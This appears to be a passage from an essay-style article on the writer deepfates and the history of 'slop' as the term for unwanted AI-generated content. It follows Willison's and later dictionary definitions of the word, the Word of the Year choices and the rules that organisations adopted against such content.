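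Elsewhere deepfates sounds much more like the people Read had in mind. The ninth issue opens with the claim that every individual can now be "a startup, a brand, a publisher, a movie studio". In *Hacker in Residence* they take credit for having "doubled the growth rate" at Replicate, and say they presented the WorldSim evening as "alpha leaked to Twitter". Alpha is investors' slang for an edge over the market, and Read uses the word to mock influencers.

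The newsletter's focus on open models over closed platforms also served Replicate's business. Replicate sold access to models and could host the open ones, while OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to their own. Many items end with a link to try the model on Replicate. deepfates made fun of this promotion but kept doing it. The tenth issue signs off with "Consume and obey", which recalls the hidden commands on the billboards in John Carpenter's film *They Live*, followed two sentences later by "Run AI with an API on Replicate."

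Some of deepfates's recommendations, such as repeng and a speech-to-text program that runs free in the reader's browser, earned Replicate nothing. That makes the newsletter hard to dismiss as advertising, though Read's word "influencer" still seems fair for someone whose job included making a company's products look fun. The jokes probably didn't earn much. Garden State Llama's page records 102 runs, and Replicate charges $0.0014 a second, or about $5 an hour, for the hardware on which people can train their own variants of it.

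## How "slop" became the word for unwanted AI content

deepfates made what is probably their most influential remark on 6 May 2024, when they wrote on X that they were watching "in real time as 'slop' becomes a term of art". They compared the word with "spam", the term for unwanted email, and predicted that slop "is going in the dictionary as the term for unwanted AI generated content".

deepfates' account later disappeared and took the post with it, but other people had copied the wording. O'Toole (2024), in *Word*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, gives the time as 9:21 in the morning. The post's ID number shows that this was Eastern time, so it was 6:21 in San Francisco. O'Toole also recorded deepfates' display name, "google bard", after a chatbot that Google had renamed Gemini that February.

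The name fit because deepfates was quoting a complaint about Google. Gabe (@allgarbled) had written, sarcastically, that it was cool how every search now began with "a wall of LLM slop that is completely useless". *Stop the Slop*, on One Man and His Blog, reproduces the complaint, which it says included a screenshot of Google's Search Generative Experience, a trial that put an AI-written answer above the usual links for some users.

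The programmer Simon Willison saw deepfates' post the next day. He responded on 8 May with *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024), which argued that sharing unreviewed AI output with other people is rude and that "slop" was the ideal name for it. Willison, who is enthusiastic about language models, wrote that not all AI-generated content is slop, just as not all promotion is spam. It becomes slop if it is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". His example was a Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank as a tourist attraction.

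Newspapers soon called Willison. The Guardian ran an article on slop on 19 May, and in *Spam, junk … slop?* Willison repeats what he told the paper. Before people had the word "spam", he said, not everyone understood that sending unwanted marketing was bad behaviour, and he hoped "slop" would help people see unreviewed AI content the same way. The *New York Times* followed in June, five weeks after deepfates' post, whereas the shoggoth drawing took five months to reach the same newspaper. The Star's *First came ‘spam’. Now, with AI, we’ve got ‘slop’* (2024), a reprint of the *Times* report, quotes the linguist Adam Aleksic, who thought the new meaning had not yet reached a broad audience but had promise because everyone already knew the word. The reporter was less sure and wondered if it would end up in the "slang dustbin" with "cheugy" and "bae".

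### Unwanted, unrequested or just bad

deepfates' post reports a change in usage and predicts how it will end, but it also contains a definition. An email is spam because the recipient doesn't want it, however well somebody wrote it. By analogy, what makes a piece of AI writing slop is the reader's attitude to it, and its quality matters only as far as it affects that attitude. Willison's test is different. On his blog's page for the subject, Willison, in *40 posts tagged “slop”*, shortens it to content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". Both conditions concern what people did, so an outsider could in principle check them.

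Suppose an office worker has a chatbot summarise a long report and sends the summary to a colleague. If the colleague asked for it and is glad to have it, it isn't slop under either definition. If she didn't ask for it, it is slop under deepfates's definition when she finds it irritating, even if the sender checked it line by line. Under Willison's, it is slop only if the sender didn't check it, so a summary the sender never read is slop even if she welcomes it.

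Neither definition deals well with a summary that she asked for and was pleased to get, but later found to be wrong because nobody had checked it. Willison would surely object to it, since his original complaint was about sharing unreviewed text, but his two-part definition doesn't cover it. In March 2026 he quoted a Bluesky user called Neurotica, who defined slop as something that "takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce", which does cover the summary. Neurotica's example was a coworker who sends raw output from Gemini. This definition is arguably too broad, because it also covers a boss forwarding a forty-page document with the single word "Thoughts?", even if no AI was involved.

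Defining slop as "unwanted" raises a different problem, because people want different things. In *Shrimp, slop, spam*, DiResta describes studying about 120 Facebook pages that published AI-generated images, including the "Shrimp Jesus" pictures. They got millions of engagements. Some of the followers looked fake, and Facebook was recommending the images to people who didn't follow the pages, but many users evidently liked them. Under deepfates' definition, the pictures weren't slop for those users. DiResta would rather judge by intent, asking whether the maker is trying to reach people or only to get promoted by the software that decides what people see. She admits this is hard to tell from outside.

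Willison hasn't kept strictly to his own definition either. In April 2025 he learned that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written arguments in a Reddit debating forum, some with invented life stories. He called this "grade A slop", although he noted that the researchers had reviewed the comments first. In early 2026 he told the *New York Times* that most of what bots were writing on Moltbook, a social network for bots, was "complete slop", though nobody was thrusting it on anyone. He has also used the word for his own work. In August 2024 he asked Gemini to turn a Google research paper into a web page and posted the result without checking all of it. When he searched for the paper's title and found his page was already the third result, he added a tag to keep "this unverified AI slop" out of Google's index.

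These uses suggest that the word was always used more loosely than its definitions imply. Willison seems to use it whenever AI text wastes people's time or deceives them, and the two conditions describe the most common way it does so.

### Who gets the credit

deepfates did not coin the word and did not claim to have done so. Their post says that the change was already under way, and it quotes somebody who was already using the word. According to The Star, people seem to have begun calling AI material slop after the first popular AI art generators came out in 2022, in places such as 4chan, Hacker News and the comments on YouTube. O'Toole found an example in *Rolling Stone* from 27 January 2024, in which the journalist Robert Evans explains "synthetic information" as the fancy term for AI-generated slop.

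Some of the press credited Willison anyway. In *The Internet Brought Us 'Spam.' AI Is Bringing Us 'Slop'*, Lacort calls him the developer who coined the term, although Willison had told the *Times* that he "might actually have been quite late to the party!" One Man and His Blog credits Gabe's complaint with changing the language. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* probably has the fairest short account, which is that uses go back at least to 2022, deepfates popularised the term two years later, and Willison spread it further. Reporters probably preferred Willison because he uses his real name and answers email, while deepfates was a pseudonym on an account that soon vanished.

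It is harder to tell whether the post caused the word to spread or only recorded it. Part of its influence is well documented, since Willison wrote his article because of the post and both newspapers then quoted him. The post's wording may also have spread. *The Internet's AI Slop Problem Is Only Going to Get Worse* (Read, 2024), a long article in *New York* magazine that September, introduces slop as "a term of art, akin to spam", according to an excerpt on a Social Science Research Council website. That is very close to deepfates' post. Max Read, who had mocked the postrats a year earlier, may have taken the phrase from deepfates or from Willison's quotation, or arrived at it himself.

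In mid-May, about a week after Willison's article, Google added AI Overviews, the successor to the trial Gabe had complained about, to ordinary search results in the United States. One overview suggested adding nontoxic glue to pizza so that the cheese would stick. The *Times* dates the rise of "slop" to that launch, but the article is another possible cause, and the two are almost impossible to separate by date.

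Another word Willison promoted offers a rough test of how much his support mattered. On 9 May, a day after his article, he proposed "slom" for spam made with AI and drew a diagram to go with it. He had the same blog and many of the same readers, but "slom" didn't catch on. It doesn't appear even in Making Science Public's *From sloppers to slopocalypse* (2026), a language scholar's long and affectionate catalogue of words related to slop. A well-placed blogger's support evidently isn't enough to make a word succeed. "Slop" was already in use, and millions of people would soon need a word for unwanted AI content.

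The post therefore probably brought "slop" to the press somewhat sooner and helped establish the comparison with spam, though the word would very likely have reached the press without deepfates.

### Into the dictionary

deepfates' prediction nearly came true within the year. In November 2024 Oxford put "slop" on its shortlist for Word of the Year, where it lost to "brain rot". The following November the Australian Macquarie Dictionary (2025) chose "AI slop", and so did the public in a separate vote. Macquarie's committee picks from words that have entered the dictionary during the past year, so this choice fulfils the prediction literally. *The Economist* chose "slop" as well, after OpenAI released its video generator Sora, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Merriam-Webster's Word of the Year for 2025 Is 'Slop'*.

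Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), dated 14 December, made the same choice in the United States. It traces "slop" from soft mud in the 1700s to pig feed and then to rubbish in general, and describes the new use as "less fearful, more mocking" than most talk about AI. It also says of the year's slop that "People found it annoying, and people ate it up." The American Dialect Society chose "slop" too, in a January vote with more than three hundred participants. Zimmer (2026), in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*, reports that "AI slop" had been a nominee the year before, but that "slop" could now stand on its own.

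The definitions changed along the way:

| Definition | Does it have to be unwanted? | Does it have to be poor? | Does there have to be a lot of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepfates, May 2024 | yes | no | no |
| Willison, May 2024 | unrequested, and also unreviewed | no | no |
| Oxford shortlist, November 2024 | "indiscriminate or intrusive" sharing | yes, or inauthentic or inaccurate | no |
| Macquarie Dictionary, November 2025 | "not requested by the user" | yes | no |
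| Merriam-Webster, December 2025 | no | yes | usually |
| American Dialect Society, January 2026 | no | yes | yes |

The two definitions from May 2024 depend on whether the reader wanted the content, regardless of its quality, while the two most recent depend on quality instead. This change makes the word easier to use, since a person can call a video slop without knowing who asked for it. But the word now criticizes the work rather than the manners of whoever sent it, and people disagree about quality much more than about whether they asked for an email.

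### Rules against slop

Willison hoped that having the word would make people behave better. A few organisations did change their rules, and one used the word in the rule itself. Daniel Stenberg runs curl, a free program that other software uses to transfer data. On 6 May 2025, exactly a year after deepfates' post, he announced that everyone reporting a security flaw in curl would have to say whether they had used AI, and that his team would immediately ban anyone whose report it judged to be "AI slop". He compared the flood of reports to an attack meant to overload a server.

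Later that month the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of nonexistent books credited to real authors. Nobody at the paper had reviewed the list, because it came in a supplement bought from another company. The owner then said it would require its own editors to oversee such material, a policy close to Willison's second condition. In November 2025 Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. It applies even to articles the editor has checked, so it is stricter than Willison would be.

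The word probably didn't cause any of this. Stenberg was overwhelmed by bad reports and the *Sun-Times* had embarrassed itself, and both would probably have acted even if everyone had kept saying "AI garbage". The word gave Stenberg a short way to state his rule. There is no good evidence that having a word for unreviewed AI text has led fewer people to publish it. In May 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher was still asking people who reported problems in a piece of software to send only the command they ran, what they expected, what happened and the exact error, instead of a chatbot's elaboration of it. Spam isn't an encouraging precedent either, since people have had that word for decades and still need filters.

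### Slop for everything

By 2026 the word had broadened. Making Science Public notes that people now use it as shorthand for any AI-generated content, good or bad. A LessWrong post from that year, *LLM Style Slop is Absolutely Everywhere*, applies it to anything that reads as though a language model wrote it, but says that at least two of the four "slop-style" LessWrong posts its author had come across seemed valuable and sincere.

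Meanwhile, other people used "slop" for things unrelated to AI. The Dialect Society's definition in *ADS 2025 Word of the Year (WOTY)* also allows "slop" to be combined with other words to describe anything worthless and mass-produced. Read suggested on Bluesky that "slop" means something optimised until it has no texture left, and gave the examples "carslop" for aerodynamic SUVs and "crustaceanslop" for crabs.

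Some of the new compounds are more precise than "slop". "Slopsquatting" names a security problem. A language model writing code sometimes calls for a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker publishes a malicious package under that name, and the next programmer who trusts the model installs it. Other compounds are insults. A "slopper" is someone who asks a chatbot before doing anything. Harrypedia's *What Is AI Slop?*, an unsigned and not very reliable explainer, says that "Microslop" became popular after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the industry to get beyond "arguments of slop vs sophistication". Oxford University Press' *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (2026), published on 1 December, defines its winner as low-quality propaganda that people make with generative AI and distribute widely online. This definition keeps very little of deepfates'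 "unwanted", because people often enjoy propaganda for their own side.

In Scientific American, Deni Ellis Béchard objects to the wider use of the word. He argues that cheap media have always produced rubbish and that some art has come out of it. The hacks of London's Grub Street were so notorious that Samuel Johnson put "grubstreet" in his dictionary, but Johnson worked there too, and Francis Ford Coppola trained on B-movies. Sean Monahan makes a similar point in his essay "sloptimism". According to Dazed's summary, he says Oscar-bait films and the Hallmark channel existed long before generative AI.

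The history is sound, but it isn't quite an answer to people who dismiss everything made with AI. Béchard says that slop now costs almost nothing to make but takes up a lot of other people's attention. Nobody has time to give each AI-made item a fair hearing, so ignoring all of them can be a sensible policy even if it is unfair to the good ones. The narrow meaning also suited the people who first promoted it, because a word for bad AI content left room for their own work. Willison builds things with language models, and deepfates makes AI art and bots and was then working for Replicate.

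Béchard says that both Willison and deepfates were careful to specify that not all AI content is slop. Willison did say so, but deepfates only implied it with the word "unwanted", and doesn't seem to have commented publicly on what has happened to the term since.

deepfates did, however, enter Unslop, a contest for AI-written fiction. The essayist Gwern's *‘Unslop AI fiction contest’ directory* lists deepfates among the semifinalists of April 2026, but not among the finalists of June. Their untitled story is about an autistic elf who uses endless text generation to do what other elves do naturally with their bodies, and Gwern thinks it can be read as an allegory of being a chatbot. On Hacker News, under networked's *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, one reader dismissed the contest's stories as "Cliche-driven" and statistically average. Another pointed out that the rules required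 a single prompt and no editing, which left a lot of room for improvement. The judges had asked for the stories, so none of them was slop by Willison's definition.
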